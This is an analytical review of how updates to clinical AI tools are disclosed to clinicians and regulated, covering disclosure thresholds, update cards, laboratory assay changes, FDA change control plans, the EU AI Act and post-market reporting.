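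Before the tool goes into use, its maker chooses a set of measurements, such as accuracy, robustness and the effectiveness of human oversight, and divides their possible values into levels. In Ferrario and Hatherley's simplest example, the only measurement is accuracy and the boundaries are 0.68 and 0.9. A tool whose accuracy falls from 0.95 to 0.92 stays in the top level. If its accuracy falls below 0.9, it drops a level, and the maker has to respond more strongly, for example with a rollback or a new regulatory assessment.

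The disclosure rule is for updates that stay within a level. In its simplest form, the maker adds up how far each measurement has moved, in either direction, from its baseline value when the tool was first deployed:

Δ = |new value₁ − baseline₁| + |new value₂ − baseline₂| + …

If this distance, Δ, is greater than a limit set in advance, ε, the maker tells users about the update. For the tool in the replay above, with a limit of 0.05, the calculation is:

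| Measurement | At deployment | After the update | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| Specificity | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| Share of over-75s flagged | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| Distance | | | 0.09 |

The distance is above the limit, so clinicians hear about the update. If the maker had measured only sensitivity and specificity, the distance would be 0.01 and clinicians would hear nothing, even though the tool would flag exactly the same patients. The choice of measurements therefore matters more than the formula. Ferrario and Hatherley say no single choice is right, and they want makers to document their reasons.

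Even with the age measurement, the rule can miss flips. Suppose a later update removes the flag from 20 patients over 75 and flags 20 others over 75, without changing the number of correct results. All three measurements stay the same, so the distance does too. One remedy is to add a fourth measurement, the share of patients who get the same result as from the version first deployed. This share starts at 1 and would fall to 0.941 in the replay above, where 59 of 1,000 patients got a different result. That drop alone would exceed the limit.

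Including more measurements in the comparison can count the same change twice if the measurements are related. With its threshold at 0.480, the new Lunit version flagged 65 more people without TB than the old version. Those 65 people lower specificity by 0.027 and raise the share of people flagged by 0.024, for a total change of 0.051. With a limit of 0.05, neither change would require a notice by itself, but the two together would. Makers can reduce this problem by giving measurements different weights, and Ferrario and Hatherley also allow deteriorations to count more than improvements.

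Ferrario and Hatherley measure each version's distance from the one first deployed rather than from the previous one, so a series of small updates doesn't go unnoticed. Five updates that each move a measurement by 0.02 in the same direction add up to 0.10. But if the maker of the invented tool rolled back its update, the share of over-75s it flags would return from 0.38 to 0.30 and the distance would be zero. Clinicians would not be told, even though they had got used to the higher figure. The maker could avoid this by also measuring from the last version it had told clinicians about.

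The measurements should come from running both versions on the same cases. If the maker used two different groups of 200 patients older than 75, chance alone would change the share flagged by 5 percentage points or more over a quarter of the time.

### A stroke tool that stays within its limits

Ferrario and Hatherley illustrate the rule with an imaginary tool for emergency stroke care. It uses CT scans, maps of blood flow in the brain, the patient's age, a stroke score and the time symptoms began. It recommends treating the patient on site, transferring them to a specialist stroke centre, or monitoring and reassessing them. Doctors have little time to act, so they rely on their experience with the tool.

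Eight months after the tool's introduction, a software upgrade to the hospital network's CT scanners changes the data. The maker retrains the model on a rolling window of newer cases and adjusts its threshold to correct a small shift in false positives. AUROC improves slightly. The tool stays in its top level, and the update doesn't require a new regulatory assessment.

Cases from after the scanner upgrade are over-represented in the new training data, which changes how much weight the model gives to the blood-flow maps. The tool recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients with moderate stroke scores. In borderline cases, its recommendation switches between treatment and transfer more often than before. The pattern of overnight alerts also changes, and experienced staff notice almost immediately.

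These differences exceed the disclosure rule's limit, so a banner appears in the tool with the update's date and a warning: "Transfer recommendations for patients over 75 may differ from previous behaviour." A doctor who taps it sees a short summary of which recommendations changed, for which patients and in which direction, and what this is likely to mean for their work. The hospital's governance staff and auditors get a fuller log with the validation results and regulatory documents.

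Now suppose there was no banner. Four days after the update, a registrar (a doctor in specialist training) wrongly sends a patient for monitoring instead of to the stroke centre, and the patient deteriorates. The maker can show that the tool stayed within its approved limits, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff when it introduced the tool, but neither can show that the registrar knew the tool had begun to behave differently for elderly patients.

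Ferrario and Hatherley call this an accountability gap. They propose a documented chain in which the maker discloses the change, the hospital acknowledges it, and the registrar gets a notice suited to their role. If the maker decides that an update is too small to disclose, the maker is responsible for that decision, and reviewers can examine the decision later.

The chain would make it easier to establish who knew what, but the banner might not have helped the patient. It doesn't explain how recommendations "may differ", and a registrar in the middle of an emergency may not tap for details. The fuller summary might even mislead the registrar, because learning that the tool now recommends transfer more often for elderly patients could make a recommendation to monitor this one seem more reassuring than before. It would help the registrar more to know whether the old version would have recommended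 transfer for this patient.

### Update cards, release notes and sign-off

Hatherley suggests that makers issue an "update card" with each new version. The card would list the new performance figures and any changes in the patients who supplied the training data, the tool's biases and its known limits. It could also include any change in how readily the tool diagnoses a condition. The idea builds on model cards, short documents that describe a model's purpose and test results. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) already asked developers to say how each version differs from earlier ones.

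Hatherley sees several problems with update cards. They may be impractical for a tool that changes every other day, and they add to what clinicians have to read. They also describe the model in general, so they may not help with a particular patient, such as the readmission doctor's 81-year-old.

Longer release notes suit the people who decide whether to install an update. Unlike clinicians on a ward, they have time to read a technical document and can ask the maker questions.

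An hour's training would be worthwhile for a large change, but not for every small adjustment to a threshold. *Hospital-wide survey of clinical experience with artificial intelligence* describes one large change, at a general hospital that replaced version 2 of its chest X-ray tool with version 3 in March 2021. The same doctors went from using a tool that marked three types of abnormality to one that marked nine.

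Requiring clinicians to click to acknowledge a notice gives the hospital a record that they received it, but not that they understood it. Clinicians who have to click through many notices will probably learn to do so without reading them. After an error, the maker and the hospital could also use the click to blame the clinician, even if the notice was too vague to act on.

The frequency of changes affects all of these methods. A doctor who uses four tools, each updated monthly, would get 48 notices a year if every update came with one. Makers could collect small changes into two or three scheduled releases a year and issue only urgent corrections in between. That would also give clinicians time to learn how one version behaves before the next arrives. A tool that learns automatically has no releases to announce, so its maker would have to compare saved copies at regular intervals.

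The hospital could also keep the old version running in the background and show clinicians a warning only when the two versions disagreed. In the replay above, that would mean 59 warnings for every 1,000 patients. This method would work for a few weeks after an update, while clinicians adjust, but less well once the old version had become unreliable.

### How laboratories handle a new assay

Hospital laboratories have a similar problem when they switch to a different assay (a method for measuring a substance in a sample), because the same blood can then give a different number. *Real-world impact of transitioning from one lipoprotein(a) assay to another*, a study of 185,493 people, found that a new assay for a blood fat linked to heart disease changed the share of people above clinical thresholds. The paper suggests that clinicians consider repeating the test for patients near a threshold,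 particularly if their last result is many years old.

Laboratories have more settled procedures for handling a changed assay than AI users have for handling an updated tool. According to *Comparison of two ferritin assay platforms to assess their level of agreement*, an Australian laboratory that changes an assay has to give notice of the change and, as a routine part of its accreditation, check how well the old and new results agree. This check is equivalent to running stored cases through two versions of an AI tool.

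*The Impact of Cystic Fibrosis Algorithm Changes* describes what one newborn-screening laboratory did when it stopped its own DNA testing for cystic fibrosis and sent samples to outside laboratories. In October 2022, the laboratory wrote to the screening coordinators of Alaska, Iowa, North Dakota and South Dakota for the approval its contracts required. It also revised its procedures, trained its staff and changed patients' reports to name the laboratory that had done the test.

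The laboratory did less well with the hospitals where the babies were born. Results took longer to arrive, and many more people called to ask about them. In January 2023 the laboratory began sending a letter with its reports to explain the delays.

Contracts like these would be useful for clinical AI because a hospital could require its supplier to ask before changing a tool's decision rule, giving staff time to replay their own cases. The cystic fibrosis letter shows why users should get the notice before the change takes effect.

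*Impact of Variation between Assays and Reference Intervals* explains that laboratories routinely compare the numbers from two assays but not how doctors would interpret them. Two assays can agree closely overall and still produce flips, where a patient's result is normal on one assay and abnormal on the other.

*Longitudinal evaluation of external quality assessment results* recommends printing the method next to each result for three blood markers that doctors use to monitor cancer. *The specificity trap in routine tumor biomarker interpretation* recommends adding the previous result, its date, the size of the change and, where needed, a short warning. It also advises using the same laboratory and assay throughout follow-up, because a change of method can be mistaken for a change in the disease.

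AI tools that rescore the same patient could borrow this format. If a patient's sepsis risk rose from 20% to 35% overnight, the display could show that a new version produced the second figure and what the old version would have given that morning, perhaps 33%. The doctor would then know that most of the rise came from the patient's condition, not the update.

The comparison with laboratories has limits. Li and Plebani explain that laboratories can tie many measurements to a common reference through a documented chain of calibrations, and that a model's prediction has no such chain. Laboratories can also often convert results between two assays for the same substance, because the results are closely related. Retraining a model can raise one patient's score and lower another's, so there is no simple conversion between old and new scores.

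Codlin and colleagues point out that companies usually give a new TB laboratory test a new name, as when Xpert MTB/RIF Ultra followed Xpert MTB/RIF, but sell updated AI software under the same name.

### What makers send, and whether notices work

None of these papers tests an update notice on clinicians. Ferrario and Hatherley leave it to future work to test which designs help people rely on a tool appropriately, and Hatherley's doubts about update cards are also based on argument rather than testing. The trial of warnings next to a chatbot's advice gives some reason for hope, but those warnings did not tell the doctors that anything had changed.

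There is also little evidence on what makers send to hospitals. Codlin and colleagues report that developers of TB software have given little guidance on how their versions differ or how programmes should adjust, and that programmes have discovered changes affecting accuracy only by investigating for themselves. Qin and colleagues call for an independent centre to test each new version quickly, which would spare every programme from doing its own replay. Hatherley cites research showing that developers often do not revise their documentation when they update a model.

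The most systematic count comes from *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), which scored the public documentation of nine companies that sell access to general-purpose AI models. All nine gave their models dated or numbered versions, but only five documented a way for customers to stay on a fixed version. Only two published a list showing which version each general model name currently refers to. Makers of clinical tools may tell their customers more, but none of these studies includes a comparable count of their notices.

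## When an updated tool needs new regulatory approval

In Ferrario and Hatherley's stroke example, the maker retrained the model and moved its threshold without needing a new assessment. But regulators authorise a device based on evidence about one version, and after enough changes that evidence no longer applies to the device in use. American and European law differ on which changes need new approval, though both let makers settle some changes in advance.

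### Freezing a tool or letting it learn

The simplest rule is to authorise one locked version and review every later version as if it were new. The FDA traditionally worked much like this. According to the Congressional Research Service, the agency generally requires a further submission, such as a new 510(k), when a device has to change after it goes on sale. In a 510(k), the maker argues that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. IntuitionLabs counts 1,553 510(k) entries on the FDA's list of AI devices, or 96% of the total.

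Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, give the example of ContaCT, which looks for blocked arteries in brain scans and alerts a specialist. The FDA authorised it with a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 89%. Its maker might later want to train it on more images or add information from patients' records. If each change needs its own review, hospitals keep using the weaker version until that review is finished.

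If makers could release updates freely, patients would depend on the makers' own judgement that each update was an improvement. Makers also have commercial reasons to change a product without improving it. Feng and colleagues point out that competitors struggle to compare their products with one that keeps changing, and that a supposedly new and improved version can raise sales.

### How acceptable updates add up to a worse device

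A regulator could instead fix a test in advance and let any update that passes go on sale. Feng and colleagues, who studied how to design such a test, call an update acceptable if it is better on at least one measure, such as sensitivity, and worse by no more than a small margin on any other. Without a margin, an update that greatly improved sensitivity would fail if it lost even a trivial amount of specificity.

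Suppose a tool starts with a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, and the margin is 5 percentage points. Each update lowers one of the two figures by 2.5 points and raises the other by 1.25, and the updates alternate between them. (The starting figures are invented, but Feng and colleagues used this pattern of losses and gains in a simulation.)

| Updates so far | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
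| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 87.5% | 91.25% |
| 2 | 88.75% | 88.75% |
| 8 | 85% | 85% |
| 16 | 80% | 80% |

Each update is acceptable compared with the version before it, but after 16 updates the tool misses twice as many patients with the disease as it did at the start and raises twice as many false alarms among those without it. Drug researchers call this decline bio-creep, which can happen when each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the last.

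Comparing every update with the original version would stop the decline at the second update, when sensitivity and specificity have both fallen below 90%. But that rule would let later updates undo improvements. If good updates had raised both figures to 95%, a later version with 91% sensitivity and 88% specificity would still pass, despite being much worse than the tool doctors were using. In a simulation where the proposed versions alternately got better and worse, comparing them with the original worked about as badly as approving everything. Comparing them with the latest version, the rule that fails in the table, gave the best average performance.

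A second problem is that an update that should fail can pass by chance, and this becomes more likely as a maker submits more of them. If a test has a 5% chance of passing such an update, and a maker submits 20, the chance that at least one passes is 64%, assuming the tests are independent. Software makers can propose updates far more often than drug companies can propose drugs, so the problem matters more for software.

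Feng and colleagues designed two policies that deal with both problems. Each compares a proposed version with every version approved so far, and each gives the maker a limited budget of possible errors. Every test uses up part of the budget. Under the first policy, the maker gets that part back only after the test drops out of a moving window. In the simulations, the window was 15 rounds long, and the settings kept the expected number of bad approvals in a window to 0.2 or less.

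The second policy also rewards a maker for demonstrably better versions rather than for each approval. Otherwise, a maker could collect rewards by switching back and forth between two nearly equal models, and clinicians would see results keep changing for no benefit. In the simulations, both policies controlled bio-creep while still approving most of the useful updates that simpler rules would have approved.

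These guarantees assume that the patients and data stay the same, which is often untrue for the tools that most need updating. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) addresses the harder case where they change. The tests also use only overall measures such as sensitivity and specificity, so an update could pass every comparison and still change the result for many individual patients. A regulator concerned about this could add a limit on how many patients' results an update may change.

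### The American plan for later changes

The FDA first proposed the predetermined change control plan (PCCP) in 2019, and Congress gave it a legal basis in December 2022. If a change is in the authorised plan, the maker doesn't have to apply again.

The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which the agency issued in August of that year. It recommends that a plan have three parts:

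1. The description of modifications lists the planned changes. For a sepsis tool, this might be retraining the same type of model on newer records with the same inputs.
2. The modification protocol sets out how the maker will develop, test and release each change, including the results a new version must achieve.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the maker will reduce the risks.

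The FDA's 2024 edition of the same guidance, which the current edition replaced, covers updates made by people and updates made automatically by software. A continuously learning tool could therefore have a plan, but its maker would have to describe in advance how the tool would learn and how each change would be tested before it took effect. This is difficult if the model changes after every patient.

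*Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* describes the August 2025 guidance as ruling out plans that give blanket permission for autonomous learning, new intended uses or unrestricted replacement of the model.

Separate draft guidance from 2024, which covers plans for all kinds of device, shows more clearly what the FDA is reluctant to allow. According to King & Spalding, a law firm, the agency wants a plan to contain only a few specific changes that the maker can verify. The FDA Group, a consultancy, lists changes that don't belong in a plan, including new patient populations, fixes for safety problems or recalls, and most changes that may need new clinical data. Under these terms, the maker of a sleep-analysis tool for adults couldn't use a plan to extend it to children.

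The limit on scope matters because, as Feng and colleagues note, companies have an incentive to list as many possible changes as the FDA will accept.

### Changes outside the plan

An American maker with an authorised plan has three possible routes for an update:

| Type of change | What the maker has to do |
|---|---|
| Too minor to need a new submission | Document the change in its own quality records |
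| Significant, but in the plan and carried out as the plan requires | Run the plan's tests and release the update if it passes |
| Significant and outside the plan, or carried out in some other way | Apply to the FDA before releasing it |

A change to a device with a 510(k) is significant in this sense if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The rule is stricter for the highest-risk devices, which need a full premarket approval (PMA). For these devices, other effects on safety or effectiveness can also require a submission, and the maker periodically reports minor changes to the FDA.

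The maker is the first to judge which row applies, so a small adjustment to a threshold could reach hospitals without any regulator reviewing it. It also wouldn't appear in counts of authorised updates such as Wu and colleagues'. If a plan covers retraining but the new version fails one of the plan's tests, the maker can't release that version under the plan.

When another company files a 510(k) comparing its device with one that has a plan, the FDA requires it to use the version authorised before any changes under the plan. This stops a version that has deteriorated through planned updates from becoming the standard for the next device, but it doesn't prevent a similar decline through a chain of ordinary 510(k)s, each comparing a device with its predecessor.

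### What users have to hear

Under the 2022 law, the FDA may require a plan to include labelling that lets people use the device safely as it changes. The agency may also require the maker to notify users if the device doesn't function as intended under the plan. The notification power doesn't obviously cover an update that works as planned but changes which patients trigger an alert.

When an update succeeds, users depend mainly on non-binding FDA recommendations to learn about it. *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, a review of the guiding principles for such plans, explains that users should have clear information about a device's performance and intended use both before and after a change. The FDA also recommends a public summary of the planned changes, the tests, the results a new version must achieve and how the maker will tell users. Once authorised, a plan is part of the device's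 authorisation, so a promise in it to notify users carries more weight than general advice.

A summary written at authorisation still can't tell a doctor which patients' results will change, because the maker hasn't built the new version yet.

The best evidence on whether and how makers promise to notify users comes from *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026). According to Eglovitch, 74% of the plans in the study included a way to notify users. Of those, 70% relied on changes to the labelling or instructions, 33% on a notice in the software, 30% on direct correspondence and 18% on release notes. Over half used more than one method.

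Only about a quarter of all the plans (33% of 74%) included an on-screen notice in their public summaries. A revised instruction manual meets a documentation requirement, but the registrar in the stroke example would have been very unlikely to consult one in an emergency. Some plans may include more than their public summaries show, and these figures don't measure whether a notice reached anyone.

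The same study counted 43 plans, equal to 5.4% of the AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, and this is still the latest count across all device types. The first plan dates from the third quarter of 2023. Dabek and colleagues found that makers with different amounts of experience had obtained plans, so the number probably isn't low because only large companies can manage the process. They couldn't identify why other makers hadn't obtained plans.

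### Fibresolve's plan

Fibresolve is an example of how a plan works in practice, although the only detailed account comes from its maker. The FDA authorised the plan with the first version. The second version kept the original neural network and added another to handle the new inputs. The maker trained the new network on the same group of patients as the first version, so the update wasn't based on patients at hospitals using the tool.

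Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues report that the plan set two kinds of test for the new version. Its sensitivity and specificity each had to be less than 10 percentage points below the original's, allowing for chance. It also had to meet the same fixed requirements as the original of a sensitivity above 30% and a specificity above 80%.

A margin of 10 points seems generous, since it would allow about 22 more false positives among the 217 patients without IPF. The maker based the margin on the lower limit of the first version's measured performance. Sensitivity had been 41%, but with only 83 IPF patients in the study, the true figure could plausibly have been as low as 31%. The drawback of this method is that a less precise measurement of the first version allows a larger drop in performance in the second.

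The fixed requirements were stricter. To show a sensitivity above 30% at the usual 5% level of significance, a tool has to identify about 33 of the 83 patients with IPF. The first version had identified 34. To show a specificity above 80%, a tool has to correctly rule out IPF in about 184 of the 217 other patients, and the first version had done so in 188. On these patients, the second version could therefore have lost only one correct positive and four correct negatives and still met both requirements, but it gained three of each.

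In a larger study, the same requirements would allow a much bigger loss of sensitivity, because a measured sensitivity only slightly above 30% could be enough to show that the true value was above 30%.

Both tests compare the tool with its original version or with fixed figures, so a long series of small losses could not add up to more than the tests allow. But like any rule of this kind, they don't protect later gains. If the second version is better than the original, a third could lose the improvement and still pass.

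Reusing the same 300 patients would be a further weakness. The more versions a maker tests on one group, the more likely one is to pass by luck or because the developers have learned what works on those patients. For this reason, Feng and colleagues require newly collected data for every test. The protocol also called for checks that no subgroup did worse, but Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues describe their subgroup results as exploratory, and many of the groups were too small to rule out a sizeable drop in performance.

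The update introduced a new type of neural network and three new inputs but changed the result for only ten of the 300 patients. The new Lunit version that Codlin and colleagues tested would have sent 570 more people for a tuberculosis test if the programme had kept the old threshold. The extent of the software changes is therefore a poor guide to an update's effect on care.

### Substantial modification in Europe

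In the European Union, makers of AI medical devices must satisfy two laws, the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) and the AI Act. The AI Act treats most AI medical devices that need outside certification as high-risk. Before selling a high-risk system, the maker must complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the law's requirements. A private certifier called a notified body carries out this check for many medical devices.

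Under Article 43(4) of the Act, a substantial modification to an AI system requires a new conformity assessment. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change, made after the system goes on sale or into use, that the maker did not foresee or plan in the first assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alter the purpose for which the system was assessed.

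Ferrario and Hatherley interpret this as a test of identity. The law treats a tool as the same system as long as changes stay within what the first assessment covered, but a substantial modification makes it a different system that needs its own assessment. They add that a tool can remain the same system in law while changing enough that its users need to treat it differently. A doctor who has learned when to trust the tool might have to relearn this after an update, even if the tool is legally the same.

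The test also doesn't depend on how much the tool differs from the previous version. On a literal reading, a series of small unplanned losses in performance would trigger it only when they affected compliance. This resembles Fibresolve's fixed requirements, but the Act sets no general minimum accuracy for medical tools, so the maker and its assessor have to decide at what point a tool no longer complies.

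Changes that the maker specifies in advance are exempt if its technical documentation describes them. This is the closest European equivalent to an American PCCP. But *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the description must be. A maker could name the data, the tests and the largest acceptable loss of performance, which would give an assessor something to enforce. It could also write only that it will retrain the model each year on new records, which would leave most of the decision to the maker.

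In 2023, the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) issued joint principles that require makers to define planned changes clearly and in a way that others can verify.

### Significant change under device law

The MDR has no direct equivalent of a "substantial modification". The official guidance on a similar term, "significant change", is MDCG 2020-3, which covers only devices with certificates from before the MDR. Those devices can stay on sale for a transitional period if their makers don't significantly change their design or intended purpose. For devices certified under the MDR itself, changes are controlled mainly through the notified body and the maker's quality management system.

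In Europe, a maker that retrains a model might therefore have to ask its notified body whether the MDR certificate still covers the device, and also decide whether the retraining is a substantial modification under the AI Act. The answers could differ because the two laws use different tests. The table shows how the American and AI Act rules would probably apply to four kinds of change.

| Change | United States | EU AI Act |
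|---|---|---|
| Retraining that the maker planned and the regulator or assessor accepted | No new submission if the maker follows the plan | No new assessment |
| The same retraining without a plan | New submission if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | New assessment if it affects compliance |
| Extending an adult tool to children | New submission | New assessment, unless the first one covered children |
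| New scanner software at a hospital, with no change to the tool | No new submission | Probably no new assessment |

### When the European rules take effect

The AI Act came into force in August 2024, but its requirements for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* that amendments took effect on 27 July 2026 and delayed these requirements to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own European safety law, including medical devices, and to 2 December 2027 for other high-risk systems. Papers written before the summer of 2026 generally give the old date for medical devices, August 2027.

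Under the Act's transitional rules, tools already on sale when the high-risk requirements take effect must meet them only if their makers later make significant changes to the design. This gives makers some reason to leave an old model unchanged, even when retraining would help patients.

The rules may change again before 2028. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a revision of the MDR that would also move medical devices to a part of the AI Act where most high-risk requirements don't apply directly. If legislators adopt the proposal, device law would become the main basis for deciding when an updated AI tool needs a new assessment.

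### Can a tool change significantly if nobody edits it?

All of these rules apply when somebody changes the device. But a locked tool can also start to behave very differently because of changes elsewhere. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) sets out the view of an expert group hosted by the MHRA. It describes a retrospective evaluation of an AI system after new software on a mammography machine had altered the images. The AI model stayed the same, but its recall rate tripled.

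The group proposes judging drift by four characteristics:

- Speed is how quickly the change happens and in which direction. An abrupt change takes days or weeks, while a gradual one might take five to ten years. Even an unexpected improvement deserves investigation.
- Size can be a fall in AUROC, a loss of calibration, or the number of patients whose care would differ because of altered predictions.
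- Cause might be a new population, different equipment, or a change in how doctors diagnose the disease.
- Impact includes harm to patients, but also unfairness to particular groups, breaches of data protection law and disruption to a hospital's work.

A sudden, large change in a triage tool might call for suspending it and notifying the authorities, while a slow, small change in a screening tool might need only closer monitoring and a planned recalibration. The group recommends setting one threshold for a warning and another for action, but gives no figures, because the acceptable risk depends on what the tool does.

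The number of patients whose care would differ is an especially useful measure of the size of a change, because it would reveal changed conclusions about individual patients even when overall accuracy stays the same. This number is harder to calculate for drift than for an update, because there is no second version of the tool to compare. A hospital would need to know what the tool would have concluded if the patient's images had been made the old way.

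Drift can also have effects beyond medical safety. Drift that does little harm overall could still disadvantage a group that British equality law protects. The UK's data protection regulator also expects organisations to keep AI accurate after they start using it, because errors can make their use of personal data unfair.

The group classifies a maker's decision to move a threshold as concept drift, together with changes such as new diagnostic criteria. The effects can look alike in performance figures, but the maker decides only the threshold change. A regulator deciding who should have sought approval has to distinguish between them.

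The mammography case was clearly significant by the group's criteria, because it was abrupt and tripled the recall rate, which in live screening would send many more women for further tests. It still wouldn't fit easily within the AI Act's definition of a substantial modification, which requires a change to the AI system, and an American maker wouldn't have to send the FDA a new submission for a device it hadn't altered. The maker would instead have to act under its duties after sale, because a device must keep performing as intended throughout its life.

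This distinction is reasonable up to a point, because reassessing the same software would not fix it and would take longer than a hospital can wait. But it has an odd result when the maker tries to fix the problem. A tool that recalls three times as many women as it should can stay in use without new approval. If the maker raises the threshold to bring recalls back to normal, that changes the decision rule and may need approval.

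An advance plan could prevent the delay. The maker knows that hospitals will update their scanners, so it could specify how it will test images from new scanner software, how far it may move the threshold, and how many cancers the tool must still detect afterwards. An unforeseen repair would be harder to include, particularly if the FDA excludes fixes for safety problems from these plans. In that case, the maker would have to persuade the FDA that recalibrating for new scanners was routine maintenance, ideally before any hospital had installed the new scanner software.

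## Who must watch, report and inform after a tool is on sale

New software on a mammography machine tripled an AI system's recall rate. Nobody had changed the AI, so no new approval was required. If the system had been in live use, patients would have depended on somebody noticing the problem, reporting it and warning its users. Under device law, the maker must do much of this work as part of post-market surveillance, the duty to collect and act on evidence about a device in use. Hospitals have duties too. Clinicians have few duties specific to AI, but they remain responsible for their own decisions.

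### Maker, hospital and clinician

The maker knows what it changed in the model but may not know what a hospital has done to its scanners or records system. The hospital controls the data feed, and sometimes the threshold, but usually can't inspect the model. The clinician can examine the patient but sees only one output.

| | Usual duties | Whom it can blame |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | Test updates, collect evidence from users, report serious harm, correct faults | The hospital, for changing the data feed or not reporting a problem |
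| Hospital | Follow the instructions, monitor the tool locally, train staff | The maker, for changing the tool or explaining the change badly |
| Clinician | Judge each output, raise concerns | Both, for not telling her about the change |

Suppose a sepsis tool starts to miss patients in the same week that the maker installs a new version and the hospital replaces its laboratory software. A doctor accepts a low score for a patient who then collapses. The maker, the hospital and the doctor can each blame the other two. If the hospital has kept its data in both the old and new formats, and the maker has kept both versions of the tool, they can run each version on each format. If only the new version misses the patient, and it does so in both formats, the update caused the error. Without those records, the dispute may be impossible to settle.

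### What Americans have to report

American makers, importers and hospitals must report certain events to the FDA or, in some cases, to the maker. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) explain in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* that a maker must report a death, a serious injury, or a malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it happened again. The maker usually has 30 days, or five if it must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries but not malfunctions that hurt nobody. Individual doctors can report voluntarily.

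The reports go into a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Babic and colleagues searched it for reports on 823 AI devices cleared through the 510(k) route and found 943 from 2010 to 2023. Of these, 857 described malfunctions, 84 described injuries and two described deaths. Both deaths involved users of the same blood glucose monitor, and neither report attributed the death to the device.

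Two products, the glucose monitor and one that identifies microbes in laboratory samples, accounted for 594 of the reports, or 63%. According to the paper, fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of the reports, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. The 98% figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's own table, where the four largest product categories add up to 82%. On either figure, the database contains very little about most AI devices.

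The two products are not necessarily the most dangerous. Babic and colleagues point out that the products' makers may be more diligent about reporting, and that nobody knows how often each device is used.

The reports also leave out much of what an investigator would need:

| Missing information | AI devices | Devices in general |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
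| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

(The paper's counts for the second row give 65% for AI devices, not 73%.) The missing dates matter most for updates, because without the date of an error, readers can't tell from the report whether it happened before or after a new version arrived.

Another study, *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, covered devices cleared up to July 2023 and found that 5.2% had reported adverse events and 5.8% had been recalled, so at least a few devices were recalled without any reported adverse event.

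### Declines that never become an event

Event reporting works best when a device fails in an obvious way for one patient, as when a pump stops. If a tool predicts a 40% risk for a patient who then stays well, that is not a malfunction, because a 40% risk also means a 60% chance of staying well.

If sepsis becomes rarer and the correct risk for such patients falls to 24%, the tool is miscalibrated, but no single patient's record shows it. Babic and colleagues conclude that a system built around individual cases can't capture problems that appear only across a group.

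A decline in one subgroup is just as hard to report. In the readmission example, the updated tool was wrong about 20 of 400 elderly patients. A doctor who saw one of these errors would have no reason to think it was more than an ordinary wrong prediction. Even if she suspected a pattern, she would have to argue that the tool was malfunctioning although its overall accuracy had risen.

Clinicians may also stop using a tool that has become unhelpful, and Babic and colleagues note that nobody is likely to report this. The database would then contain no sign of the problem.

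They propose that makers send the FDA an update every three months if they have significantly changed the training data or the conditions of use have changed substantially. Makers would also test whether similar patients get similar results. The proposal would put many updates on the public record, including some that are not recorded there now. It would help researchers and hospitals more than a doctor on a ward, who may not read the database and, even if she did, might learn of a change up to three months late. Makers would still decide which changes were significant.

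### The FDA's questions about performance in use

The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) acknowledged that makers evaluate many AI devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which aren't designed to predict how a device will behave as conditions change. The agency asked how people measure performance in real use, what prompts them to investigate and how they respond to a decline. It also asked which design features, training or communication strategies work best "as systems evolve", which comes close to asking how to tell clinicians about an update.

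The comment period closed on 1 December 2025. The request proposed no change in policy, and the agency has since consulted further and made plans for guidance. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on generative AI devices that also covers monitoring after sale. According to Mondaq, the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before such devices go on sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards. That would be risky if the monitoring consisted mainly of the event reports described above.

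The FDA's priorities for fiscal year 2027 include finalising its guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life, which has been in draft since January 2025 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). FDA guidance isn't binding, so even the final version wouldn't by itself create a duty to tell clinicians about updates.

### Decision support outside device law

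Decision-support software falls outside American device law only if it meets several conditions. It must not analyse medical images, and professionals must be able to review the basis for its recommendations instead of relying mainly on them. According to Mondaq, the FDA's January 2026 guidance on decision support keeps this distinction. A tool that reads CT scans therefore can't qualify for the exclusion, while a score that shows the points for each finding might.

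Makers of software excluded from device law don't need FDA authorisation for updates and don't have to report malfunctions to the agency. An update could also bring a product back under that law. For example, if the maker replaced a readable points score with a neural network, doctors might no longer be able to review the basis for its recommendations. The maker would be the first to judge whether this had happened.

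Until now, a separate set of federal rules has covered some of these tools. Hospitals often get predictive tools with their electronic records software, and most hospitals buy software certified under a programme run by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC). A 2024 rule called HTI-1 required developers of certified software to supply "source attributes" for predictive tools that came with it, as Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains.

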